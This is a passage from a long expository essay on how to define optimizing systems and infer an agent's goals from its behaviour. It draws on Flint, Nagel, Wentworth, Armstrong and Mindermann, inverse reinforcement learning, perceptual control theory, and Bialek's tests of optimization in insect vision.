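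No optimizing system lasts forever. A tree sealed in a chamber would run out of energy, die and eventually decay into a mixture of gases. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki about agent foundations, describes the problem in terms of *ergodic* systems, which over a very long time spread out across all the states available to them and so eventually leave any target region. The page therefore suggests that optimization can be temporary. Flint proposes either assuming an outside source of power or asking only where a system tends to go up to some time T. Both seem reasonable, since we still call a device a thermostat even though its battery will run down.

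The requirement that the target be small causes more trouble, because the target's size depends on how we count states. Suppose we add ten on-off switches to our description of a system, and the system turns them all off at every step. The basin is then 1,024 times as large, but the target is the same size, so the system appears to do 10 more bits of optimization. One reader suggested choosing the simplest description of the possible states. This would remove the switches, but people who find different descriptions simple could still disagree about how strongly a system optimizes.

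We also have to decide which physical details to count. If we count every arrangement of atoms in a sealed box, a mushroom growing from a spore ends up with more possible arrangements than it started with, because growth releases heat. The target looks small only if we track the mushroom's shape and ignore the heat. The universe tends towards disorder, but almost all of its possible states are disordered, so Flint says the universe isn't an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one.

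### Marbles, pendulums and kidneys

Flint acknowledges that his definition is very close to the standard idea of an *attractor*, a set of states that a changing system moves towards. In a review of his essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the two are the same, and that "despite perturbations" adds nothing, because a disturbance that leaves a system in its basin can't stop it from reaching the target. That is true of a single push, but a ball that someone keeps pushing may never reach the bottom of a valley, even if no push takes it out. The phrase therefore adds something if it covers repeated disturbances.

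Kosoy mainly objects that the definition leaves out learning. She thinks of an agent as something that can steer many different worlds towards a goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. A definition based only on where a system tends to go also includes runaway global warming and the spread of bacteria. Another reader gave the example of a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any pattern of hot and cold spots.

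The idea that goal-directed systems reach the same end from many starting points is much older than Flint's essay. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow published an early version in 1943, and Gerd Sommerhoff developed another in *Analytical Biology* (1950). Patrick Suppes recounts in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012) that the philosopher Ernest Nagel endorsed this approach in *The Structure of Science* (1961). For Nagel, goal-directed behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach a goal by different paths or from different starting points, and *persistent* if the system adjusts when something threatens to stop it. These two properties correspond closely to Flint's basin and disturbances, and *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) still uses both of Nagel's terms.

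Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, illustrates the account with the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. When the concentration drifts, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom from any side, and a pendulum returns to rest after a gust of wind. Nagel saw that if these counted as goal-directed, nearly every process would, and the term would be useless.

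He tried to exclude them by requiring that independent variables govern a goal-directed system. Bedau tests several versions of this requirement. If two independent variables are enough, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes its length. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum with a magnet under it passes. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood.

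Nagel later proposed that the system's structure must connect the disturbance with the correction. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up. If we disconnect the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. Bedau answers that the marble's correction also depends on structure, because it stops if we smash the bowl. Requiring a complicated connection does not help either. We could make the length of a pendulum's rubber band depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, but it would still be only a pendulum.

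Bedau concludes that a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl isn't goal-directed because its movement has no value, not because the marble is too simple. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using an organ built like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as before, but its movement now benefits the creature and serves its goal. This argument seems to conflate having been optimized with optimizing, which Hubinger and colleagues separate. Being part of the organ gives the marble a purpose, but it doesn't make the marble any better at pursuing a goal. Conversely, a thermostat in an abandoned house keeps correcting the temperature although nobody benefits.

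Retargetability distinguishes the thermostat from the marble more clearly than Nagel's conditions do, but the difference is still one of degree, since moving the magnet under Bedau's pendulum would also change where the pendulum comes to rest.

*Defining optimization* accepts that attractors are optimizers and treats agents as a more interesting class of them. This usage is sensible as long as we don't infer that something optimized the attractor. A ball in a natural valley optimizes in Flint's sense although nothing optimized it, while a bottle cap has been optimized but doesn't optimize anything.

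### Where to draw the boundary

One reader of Flint's essay noticed that whether the capped bottle counts as an optimizing system depends partly on his choice of basin. Suppose the basin also includes water molecules elsewhere in the room, and the cap lets molecules into the bottle but not out. All the water would eventually gather in the bottle, so this would be an optimizing system. A bottle with an ordinary cap would still not be one, because the cap keeps outside water out.

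The reader's special cap resembles Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used to probe the laws of heat. Inés Samengo (2017) uses the demon in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* to argue that goals depend on where an observer draws a boundary. The demon operates a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass from right to left but not back. Eventually all the gas is on the left.

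Suppose there are 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side. Recording which side each one is on takes 100 bits at the start and none at the end. An observer who sees only the gas could therefore describe it as wanting to shrink. But the laws of physics are reversible, so the information about where the molecules started can't disappear. It is now in the demon's memory. If we include the demon in the system, no information has been lost and the system no longer appears to have a goal.

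Samengo argues that any goal-directed system takes many starting states to a few final ones, so it must pass information about its starting state to something outside it. Plants seem to grow towards a goal because we count the new growth as part of the plant but not the waste it leaves behind. She concludes that purposeful agents exist only because observers divide up the world in a particular way.

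Flint wants to include everything relevant in one closed system, but if we tracked every particle in that system, different starting states would always lead to different final states, and there would be no narrowing towards a target. He can avoid this problem by tracking only some features, such as a rolling ball's position and not the heat it produces, but then his definition also depends on a choice by the observer.

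But the choice isn't completely free. Once we have drawn a boundary and decided what to track, whether the system ends up in fewer states is a matter of fact. Samengo also says that a good attribution of purpose has to help us predict things. If the demon doesn't work on weekends, "the gas wants to shrink" gives wrong predictions for those days, and we need a better model.

Her claim that we can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy, or disorder, falls still seems too broad. A cup of coffee loses entropy as it cools, but saying that it aims for room temperature adds nothing. Nagel raised this doubt more cautiously. He notes that people once considered falling bodies and rising smoke goal-directed, and leaves open whether the modern distinction between what is goal-directed and what isn't always has an objective basis (1961, quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*).

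### Basic agents

Wentworth treats the demon, rather than the gas, as the system to describe. In *What Is the Alignment Problem?* he defines *basic agency*, which he says captures the core idea of Maxwell's demon. A *basic agent* is a system that we can describe compactly as choosing its outputs based on its inputs, so that its surroundings come to look optimized for one consistent goal. The demon's inputs are the approaching molecules, its output is the position of the door, and the gas is what it optimizes.

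A thermostat switches a heater on and off in response to the temperature, so the room stays near the setting whether it started cold or warm and whatever the weather outside. Observing the thermostat under these varied conditions also helps narrow down what its goal is. A bottle cap isn't a basic agent because it does the same thing whatever happens around it.

Wentworth describes a basic agent as something that generates optimized-looking stuff, so he can apply the method he used for driftwood to agents too. We judge how well an agent is aligned with us by how well the things it tends to produce are aligned with what we want. A thermostat, for example, produces rooms at a certain temperature, so its alignment with the people in a room depends on how well that temperature suits them.

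The definition depends on the compression test, so it has the same weaknesses. Orseau and colleagues treated the thermostat as a borderline case, while Wentworth counts it as a basic agent. He also lists how to separate a system from its surroundings as an open problem, at least if the answer is to match human judgments. One reader suggested looking for a theory of agency that gives consistent answers wherever we put the boundary, as quantum mechanics does when we move the line between a measuring device and what it measures.

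The bacterium *E. coli* is a better example than the thermostat because its mechanism is much more complicated. It swims in a fairly straight line and then tumbles, which points it in a new random direction. When the sugar concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so it tends to keep moving toward the sugar. It ends up near a crystal of sugar from many starting points in a dish.

We can describe all this in a sentence if we mention the sugar. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview with Filan, Wentworth says that models of the cell's chemistry are huge systems of interacting parts, about as hard to interpret as the inside of a neural network. The bacterium seems to act like an agent, but he says there is no good way to turn those models into a description of it as an agent.

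## Which goal the evidence points to

A frog shoots out its tongue at passing flies and eats what it catches. Natural selection shaped this behaviour, so it was almost certainly optimized, but what it was optimized for is much less clear, and philosophers have argued about it for decades. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was an insect, and nearly every such insect was food. The goal could therefore be "catch flies", "catch small dark moving things" or "catch food", because a frog that did well by one of these standards did well by the others.

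An experimenter can test the frog on objects that fit some of the three descriptions but not others. Frogs snap at dark pellets that move past them and ignore dead flies that lie still, so size and movement clearly trigger the snap. But the frog may be after small dark moving things, in which case catching a pellet is a success, or it may be after food but bad at recognizing it, in which case catching a pellet is a mistake. Both accounts predict the same snaps, so more experiments of this kind would show in finer detail what the frog does, but not which of its catches are mistakes. Asking which effects selection favoured doesn't obviously help, because in the frog's history all three descriptions fit the same things.

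Different goals can also call for the same steps. The traveller who likes Cardiff best and one who prefers Bangkok or Amsterdam must all get to the airport first. If the three cities are equally likely, seeing her at the airport leaves all log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of uncertainty about where she is going, while seeing her at the departure gate removes it. Similarly, people with very different plans all try to get money, fuel and good health. Someone who gathers these is probably pursuing something, but we often can't tell what until they use them.

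Wentworth thinks such shared steps leave the goal especially underdetermined, though he expects varied conditions to help. If the Cardiff flight is cancelled and the traveller goes to Bangkok, we also learn her second choice. He also warns against just adopting the shortest description. If one goal takes 20 bits to state and another takes 21, and both fit equally well, the first is only twice as probable. Two observers with slightly different background knowledge could easily disagree about which is shorter.

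### Behaviour that fits no ranking

Some behaviour has the opposite problem and fits no goal of a given kind. Wentworth and David Lorell proved what they call a toy coherence theorem about this.

Suppose the traveller can fly to any of the three cities, or stay where she is, on each day of a week. Her choices alone determine where she goes, and she always knows where she is. Only the city she is in on Sunday night can matter to her. Suppose also that she never flies, whichever city she starts in. Staying in Amsterdam is optimal only if Amsterdam is at least as good as Cardiff, and staying in Cardiff is optimal only if the reverse is true, so the two must be equally good if her behaviour is optimal. The same holds for every pair, so her behaviour is optimal only if all three cities are equally good.

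The general proof works backwards from the last day. The value of being in a city on Saturday is the value of the best city the traveller can reach from there by Sunday, and we can calculate Friday's values from Saturday's in the same way. An optimal traveller always moves to the reachable city with the highest value.

If on the same day she would choose A over B from one city and B over A from another, A and B must have equal values that day. The cities where she would end up on Sunday after going to A or to B must then be equally good too. If such ties together link every possible final city, her behaviour fits no ranking except complete indifference. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that if the ties don't link every final city, some other ranking fits.

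The theorem rules out some goals but usually leaves more than one. A traveller who flies to Cardiff from everywhere must like Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam and Bangkok, but her choices don't show whether she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam. We also can't find an inconsistency by watching a single trip, because the theorem depends on what she would do from every starting city.

The restriction to Sunday night is necessary because if we could also assign rewards to the earlier days, we could give the traveller one unit for each day she doesn't fly, which would make staying put optimal. We could make any behaviour optimal by rewarding each step the agent takes heavily enough to outweigh everything later. This is the trivial-goal objection again, and we avoid it here by fixing in advance what the goal may be about. Wentworth concludes that coherence matters mainly for optimization "at a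 distance", where earlier choices serve a later result.

The result also holds approximately. If the traveller's choices are always nearly optimal, an inconsistent choice between two cities means that the cities have nearly equal value. But the proof fails if she can be unsure which city she is in, which seriously limits its application to realistic agents.

### A different dispute about coherence

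Writers on advanced AI often cite theorems to support the claim that agents must maximize expected utility or risk choosing *dominated* strategies, which are worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them establishes this claim. This is what he means when he argues that there are no coherence theorems, and it does not contradict what Wentworth and Lorell proved.

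His main objection concerns preferences with gaps. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent between the two, the dollar would make her prefer the egg. No utility function describes her preferences. She might swap the egg and dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

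*Let's look for coherence theorems* states a precise version of the claim that every undominated strategy maximizes expected utility, and gives a counterexample. Suppose there is a hidden whole number. A player can refuse to bet or name a number, and if she names one, she wins unless it is the hidden number. Refusing isn't dominated, because any number she names could be the hidden one. But if she assigns probabilities to infinitely many numbers, some of them must be tiny. Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, she can name a number with less than a one-in-ten-million chance of being the hidden one, so betting has higher expected utility than refusing. Refusing is therefore undominated, but it doesn't maximize expected utility, whatever probabilities she assigns. The example depends on there being infinitely many numbers, and the post leaves open whether the claim holds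 for games with a maximum length.

Even if Thornley is right about all this, the toy theorem is unaffected, because it concerns whether behaviour fits at least one ranking of final states, not whether an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit would lose anything.

### When we know how someone plans

If we allow rewards at every step, we can still learn a lot about them from behaviour, provided we know how the agent turns rewards into choices. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose the traveller follows the exponential model of mistakes, so she usually picks the better option and rarely makes a serious mistake. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even complete data on her behaviour determine her rewards only up to a *potential*, an amount attached to each state.

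We can think of the potential as a bonus for entering a state and an equal penalty for leaving it. Suppose the traveller gets 5 units for arriving at the airport and loses 5 for leaving. These cancel over the whole trip, so she makes the same choices as someone who doesn't care about airports. Their choices would differ only if she could stay at the airport for good.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones, and identifies the only other way the rewards can differ, which is in situations that never arise. The lecture note also describes conventions from econometrics and machine learning for choosing one of the many reward functions that fit. These conventions are useful for calculation, but they aren't evidence that the traveller likes or dislikes airports.

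### When we don't

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered whether we can infer someone's goal without knowing how they plan. They split behaviour into a goal and a *planner*, a rule that turns goals into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Even if we could predict someone's behaviour perfectly, every goal would remain possible, because for any goal, some planner turns it into exactly that behaviour.

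The frog's snapping, for example, fits all of these:

| What the frog is after | How it goes about it |
|---|---|
| Food | It snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually food |
| Nothing | It snaps at small dark moving things whatever its goal is |
| Doing exactly what it does | It always does what scores best at that moment |
| Doing anything else | It always does what scores worst at that moment |
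| Avoiding food | It acts as if its goal were the opposite of what it is |

The three middle descriptions are absurd, and Armstrong and Mindermann call descriptions of this kind degenerate. Preferring short descriptions doesn't exclude them, because in any reasonable programming language they are almost as short as the shortest description. Anyone with a program for a sensible goal and planner can run it to get the behaviour, then add a few instructions to produce any of the degenerate descriptions. The last description differs from the first by little more than two minus signs, so we can hardly use length to tell a goal from its opposite.

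That much is proved, given a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible description of a human being is considerably longer than the degenerate ones because it has to include the person's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full description of these people would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine, and why it is an error to pay more because of those digits but not because the chocolate tastes better.

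Several obvious repairs fail. Penalizing slow programs doesn't help, because the degenerate descriptions can run almost as fast as the behaviour itself. If we penalize only complicated goals, we end up choosing "nothing" as the goal, and if we penalize only complicated planners, we get "do what scores best at that moment" as the planner. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help a person based on an inferred goal. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever the helper does, there is some goal by which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

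### What is left of the length test

A critic replied that the same argument would count against physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, which also have degenerate versions, such as an empty void followed by a law that this exact history happens. The critic also pointed out that a sensible description of a person could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour.

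Armstrong answered that predicting behaviour is like physics, but dividing it into a goal and a planner is a further step. A sensible division has to yield both the behaviour and a complete list of the person's errors. Unless there is a simple way to derive the errors from the behaviour, a description of that division must be longer than a description of the behaviour alone. He admitted that a simple derivation isn't impossible, but said that nobody has found one. He also said that two bits of information would be enough to exclude the standard degenerate descriptions, but that others almost as bad would take their place.

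How much relabelling weakens Wentworth's test depends on what we use the test for. Suppose a cat takes an efficient route to its dish from anywhere in the kitchen, and the shortest program for its behaviour has a 400-bit route finder and 8 bits for the dish's location. We could relabel this program as a planner with no goal, or as a cat that hates the dish and always acts against its own wishes, but it would still contain the instruction to find a route to the dish. So if we only want to know which result the cat's behaviour is best described as optimized for, all these descriptions give the same answer. Wentworth's conjecture about the driftwood concerns the instructions in the program, and relabelling doesn't change them.

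The test is much less reliable for identifying what someone wants but fails to get. The critic's example is a person who gives little to the poor, gives it conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. "She wants people to think she cares" is a shorter explanation than "she cares, but is stingy, vain and badly informed". The shorter explanation is sometimes right, but if we always choose it, we will tend to mistake people's failings for their goals, and the frog's mistakes for successes.

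Looking inside an agent can help identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that his hand is even better. She makes the same call in both cases, but the calculations behind it differ. To infer her goal from those calculations, however, we have to know which parts of her brain represent what, which is itself a hard problem.

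People still constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a few simple ones might be enough.

### Disturbing the quantity

One practical way to narrow down a goal is to interfere with it. William Powers, who developed perceptual control theory, proposed doing this with the *test for the controlled variable*, which *To Mix or Not To Mix* describes. We guess which quantity someone is keeping steady and disturb it repeatedly. If the person cancels the effect of the disturbances, the guess gains support. Otherwise, we discard it and try another.

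A quantity under good control barely changes, which makes it easy to overlook. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through a cold night and a mild afternoon, so the room's temperature might show almost no correlation with the heater's output. The theory predicts that input and output will have no reliable statistical relationship, according to a summary in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. According to *Living Control Systems*, a 2025 article on honeybees, the only way to identify a controlled variable is to disturb it. The article applies the idea even to the knee jerk, which it explains as a muscle resisting the stretch caused by the doctor's hammer.

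A demonstration by Powers shows how badly people do without the test. An experimenter and a volunteer each hold a pen in one end of a pair of knotted rubber bands, over a whiteboard with a dot on it. The experimenter moves one pen, and the volunteer moves the other to keep the knot over the dot. If the bands are equally stretchy, the knot stays halfway between the pens, so when the experimenter's pen moves ten centimetres to the right, the volunteer's has to move ten centimetres to the left. The volunteer's pen leaves an elaborate line on the board.

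In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a video of this and asked what the volunteer had been told to do. None of the 102 viewers in the first study got it right. Many thought the volunteer was drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In an online study, 26 of 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before answered correctly. Telling people where to look made no detectable difference. Of those asked to watch the knot, 5 of 40 were right, compared with 4 of 39 asked to watch the pen. Yet most viewers in the first two studies found the true answer highly believable once they heard it.

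Interference would quickly rule out the idea that the volunteer was trying to draw kangaroos. If the experimenter moves differently, the drawing changes completely but the knot stays put. Interference wouldn't so easily rule out another popular answer, that the volunteer was doing the opposite of whatever the experimenter did. Willett and colleagues counted this as wrong, but with equal bands it produces almost the same movements as keeping the knot still. Someone could tell the two apart by pulling the knot sideways with a thread. A volunteer who was only mirroring the experimenter wouldn't move the knot back.

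Even a well-chosen disturbance can leave doubt about the goal. In a related experiment, two people used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down. They could have been controlling either the vertical distance between the cursor and the target or the angle of the line joining them. The experimenters varied the horizontal gap, which affects the angle but not the vertical distance. Both people did worse as the gap grew. A computer model that controlled the angle accounted for 99% of this variation in performance, while one that controlled the distance accounted for 51%.

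But the distance model matched the decline well once the experimenters assumed that people see vertical distances less precisely across a wider gap. Either the goal or the planner could again explain the behavior, since people may have wanted a zero angle, or a zero distance that was hard to see. Description length helps to compare these explanations, because the distance model needed four extra numbers to describe the decline, while the angle model predicted it without them. However, the angle model was more accurate at the task overall than people were, so it needed added noise to match their scores.

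The test has limits that better experiments won't remove. Failure to cancel a disturbance doesn't always disprove the goal, since a small heater may be too weak to keep a room warm with a window open on a freezing night. A successful test may also identify only a means to the goal. Drivers steer against gusts of wind to stay in their lane, but they usually stay in their lane in order to get somewhere. The test also requires disturbing a process while it is happening, so we can't use it on a pile of driftwood whose maker has gone.

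### One look at a room

In that case we have to infer the goal from what is left behind. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how to infer a person's goals from a single snapshot of a room. In its example, Alice has been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle. She asks a robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase, which lies on the shortest route. But the vase is still intact, and it probably wouldn't be if Alice didn't care about it.

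For each candidate goal, the robot considers every past that could have led to the room as it is now. It uses the exponential model of mistakes to calculate how probable each past would be, including both actions and events, if the person had that goal. The sum of these probabilities is the probability of the room's present state given the goal. The robot favors goals that make this probability high, while accounting for how plausible each goal was beforehand.

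Suppose Alice has crossed the room 20 times, and assume that each crossing had a 1 in 4 chance of breaking the vase if she didn't care about it and a 1 in 100 chance if she did. The probability that the vase is still intact is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, if she doesn't care and 0.99²⁰, or 82%, if she does. Finding it intact therefore favours the hypothesis that she cares by a factor of about 258. After a single crossing, the factor would be only 1.3. The carpet doesn't give similar evidence about whether she likes walking on it, because it looks much the same either way.

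Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small simulated rooms. One robot followed only its instructions, another also avoided changing anything it could observe, and a third avoided closing off future possibilities.

| Situation | Instructions only | Avoid any change | Avoid closing off options | Infer Alice's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
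| Toy train moving around a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, as instructed | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, not mentioned | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase that Alice had no reason to pass | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided any change broke the train immediately, because that kept the train in the same place. The robot that inferred Alice's goal saw two apples in a basket and kept picking more. It failed in the last room because Alice's route never took her near the vase, so the vase was just as likely to be intact whether or not she cared about it. But it succeeded there when it didn't know where Alice had started, because she would have broken the vase on some of the possible routes.

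In the battery room, the robot does the right thing, but the evidence still fits more than one goal. One battery was gone and the train was running, so the robot inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. The two preferences were nearly impossible to tell apart.

The method also depends on how long the robot assumes Alice has been there. If it assumes she has taken only one or two steps, almost any goal fits. If it assumes too long a time, it becomes more confident that she wants the vase intact, which does no harm, but it concludes that she can't care much about apples because she picked only two in 100 steps. The method can also miss things that people want but didn't bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which we want very much but is there in spite of what we do.

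To tell which features of the room Alice is responsible for, the robot also has to know how the room would behave without her. This is the baseline problem again, and it would be much harder on a beach than in a simulated room. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed this requirement by training models to work backwards from the present state to the actions that probably led to it. The method could reproduce a skill from a single state of a simulated body performing it as well as possible. That is impressive, but a body in the middle of a skilled movement probably contains more evidence of its goal than most rooms contain of their occupants' goals.

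### What a goal is about

Shah and colleagues also had to choose which features of the room a goal could depend on. They told the robot to count broken vases and apples in baskets, so it never had to consider whether Alice cared about the shadow on the wall. Goals could instead be defined over raw physical states, an agent's observations, or quantities in someone's model of the world. This choice is part of Wentworth's central open problem, which is what sort of mathematical object a goal is.

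Raw physical states are the least promising way to describe a goal. If we describe the room by the position of every atom, moving a vase by a millimetre changes the state, so an astronomical number of states contain an intact vase. Listing them would take far more bits than the goal could save. People also wanted their vases intact before anyone knew about atoms.

Goals about observations fit simple devices better. Tampering with a thermostat's sensor changes the temperature at which the room settles, so Powers's test implies that the thermostat controls the sensor's reading rather than the room's temperature. According to perceptual control theory, all purposeful behaviour is the control of perceptions. That seems less natural for Alice. If she knew that somebody had broken the vase and put up a lifelike photograph of it, the right pattern of light reaching her eyes wouldn't satisfy her.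 A defender of the theory could reply that she controls a more abstract perception, of whether the vase is really there. But that perception belongs to her model of the world.

Wentworth expects goals to refer to quantities of this last kind. A program that compresses a description of the world uses variables that nobody observes directly, such as "the vase is intact" or "this hen is third", and a goal can be short because it uses them too. *An Ontological Model of User Preferences* (2023) similarly argues that preferences rank descriptions of situations rather than the situations themselves. For example, someone who prefers coffee to tea isn't comparing two particular cups. Thoma (2024) makes a related point about economics in *Reply to Hausman*. She thinks the attitudes that best explain people's choices often concern only particular aspects of what they would consume, whereas a preference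 in economics normally ranks everything they would consume.

Under this answer, it matters whose model we use. If a farmer's flock pecks in circles, "third" is a variable in his model that corresponds to nothing in the yard. With the frog, "food" is in the biologist's model, while "small dark moving thing" is closer to what reaches the frog's eye. If a frog learned to ignore pellets after spitting out a few, "food" would predict its behaviour better than "small dark moving thing". If it kept snapping at pellets all its life, "food" would add nothing to our predictions, although it might still explain why frogs snap at all.

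## Testing whether living things are optimized

Instead of working backwards from what a frog does to what it is after, we can propose a goal and measure how close an animal comes to the best performance physically possible. The physicist William Bialek, who has worked on fly vision for about four decades, explains what this takes in *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026). Anyone who claims that a living thing is nearly as good as possible at something needs to know

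- exactly which quantity it is supposed to maximize
- what stops that quantity from growing without limit
- the best value attainable within those limits
- the value that the real organism reaches
- the values that random arrangements of the same parts would reach.

The last item is a baseline distribution. If random arrangements do almost as well as the best one, a high value is weak evidence of optimization.

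Without such figures, Bialek finds, people mostly argue from general convictions. Some assume that a billion years of evolution must have produced nearly perfect designs. Others doubt that evolution could reach an optimum while the environment keeps changing. Evolutionary theory rarely settles the matter. On a dark night, for example, single photons make a measurable difference to what people see, but the receptors that detect them are among the body's most energy-intensive cells. We might estimate how much energy they use, but nobody knows how to weigh that against the benefit of seeing in the dark. Bialek therefore looks at how well an organism performs a particular task and doesn't try to calculate its overall fitness.

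### The lenses of an insect's eye

An insect's compound eye has many small lenses, each pointing in a slightly different direction. In 1952 Horace Barlow worked out how wide they should be. Suppose the head is a sphere of radius R covered in lenses of width d. Each lens takes in an angle of about d/R, so narrower lenses divide the view more finely. But light spreads out when it passes through a small opening, which blurs the image by an angle of about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength of the light. Narrower lenses make this blur worse. The total is roughly

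blur = d/R + λ/d

and it is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

d = √(λR)

The best lens is about 22 micrometres wide for green light (wavelength half a micrometre) and a head one millimetre in radius. On a head with four times the radius, it is twice as wide.

Barlow didn't adjust any number in this formula to suit insects, so measurements could have refuted it. He checked specimens in the natural history museum in Cambridge and found that, across many species, lens size grew with the square root of the head's radius. About a decade later, Richard Feynman repeated the argument in his introductory physics lectures and checked it on one species of bee, whose lenses matched to within about 10%. Barlow's comparison is better evidence. Including the factor of 1.22 from the usual formula for the blur of a round lens would alone raise the predicted width by 10%, so a match this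 close on a single species is partly luck.

A bee also loses very little if its lenses are slightly wider or narrower than the best width. According to the formula, a lens 10% too wide adds less than half a percent to the total blur, while one twice the best width adds 25%.

Insects need more from their eyes than sharpness. A wider lens helps in dim light because it catches more photons, and an acrobatic flier blurs its own view by moving. Big, slow insects that fly in the midday sun should therefore come closest to Barlow's prediction, and Bialek reports that this is broadly correct. We can tell from how an insect lives whether it should be an exception before measuring its eyes, which makes these exceptions less suspicious than ones invented after an insect failed to fit.

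### A neuron that detects motion

A fly has a neuron called H1 that responds when a large part of the scene moves. Bialek and Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck showed flies a pattern that jumped by either 0.12 or 0.24 degrees. From a single response of H1, they could correctly identify the jump about 75% of the time. The two jumps differ by roughly a tenth of the angle between neighbouring receptors in the eye.

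That sounds remarkable, but people who track single molecules under a microscope routinely beat the blur of their lenses by a similar factor. To judge the fly, we need to know the physical limit. Photons arrive at random, so every receptor's measurement of brightness is noisy. Bialek estimates the ratio of signal to noise as

SNR ≈ N × (δ/φ)² × C² × rτ

where N is the number of receptors, δ is the size of the jump, φ is the angle over which a lens blurs the image, C is the contrast of the pattern, r is the number of photons each receptor counts per second and τ is the time available. In the experiment each receptor counted about 10,000 photons per second, the contrast was about 0.1, and the fly had 10 to 20 milliseconds, so C²rτ is about 1. H1 combines signals from about 1,000 receptors. The signal therefore equals the noise when the jump is about a thirtieth of the blur, or 0.04 degrees,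 about a third of what H1 could distinguish.

A more careful calculation, using the measured noise of the receptors, puts H1 within a factor of two of the limit for the first 30 milliseconds of its response. The researchers got the same factor when they used H1's signals to reconstruct a continuously changing speed. This is strong evidence of optimization, because the limit comes from the physics of light and the receptors, and a neuron that combined a thousand signals at random would be unlikely to come close to it.

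Knowing the best possible performance can also change what we count as a mistake. If a pattern moves rigidly, we can find its speed by dividing how fast the brightness changes at a point by how steeply it changes across space. Insects seem instead to multiply signals from neighbouring receptors, so doubling the contrast quadruples the estimated speed. Although this looks like a defect, Bialek and a colleague calculated that when there is a lot of noise, the best estimate is close to the insects' method, since dividing by a small, uncertain number can produce enormous errors.

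To find out whether flies face such conditions, de Ruyter van Steveninck and his colleagues built a 187-pixel camera that imitates a fly's eye and carried it through the woods. Multiplying was close to the best method for most of what the camera recorded. Researchers still have to compare the detailed predictions with the neurons.

*Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* (2024) argues that finding a biological feature in a model optimized for a task is a compelling reason to think the feature helps with the task. It is a good reason, but a feature can also appear because something else about the design makes it unavoidable.

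### The spandrels of San Marco

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this objection famous in 1979. Their example was St Mark's in Venice, where the domes rest on rounded arches, and each pair of neighboring arches leaves a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Anyone who puts a dome on rounded arches ends up with spandrels, and the artists made good use of them by filling them with mosaics. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor could think the spaces were built to hold them.

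Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the visitor's mistake. They would divide an organism into traits, assume that each trait had a purpose, and make up a story about what the purpose was. If the story failed, they would make up another and keep the assumption. Gould and Lewontin called this the Panglossian paradigm, after the professor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that everything is for the best. A trait might instead be a side effect of how the body develops, or a result of chance and history, and it might have gained its present use only later.

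Bialek replies that their paper contains no equations and almost no numbers. Nobody has calculated that spandrels are the best shape for mosaics, and he finds it hard to imagine what such a calculation would look like. Holding up a dome is a harder problem than displaying pictures, because far fewer shapes can do it, and he thinks the spandrels are a good solution to it, perhaps an optimal one. He therefore treats the argument as a caution rather than an objection. Anyone who claims that a trait is optimized for a task has to show by calculation that the task is hard and that the trait does it nearly as well as possible.

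This seems right as advice, but it concedes Gould and Lewontin's main point, since the mosaics still don't explain the spandrels. It also means we have to find out how hard a task is, and intuition can be a poor guide to that.

### When many arrangements do well

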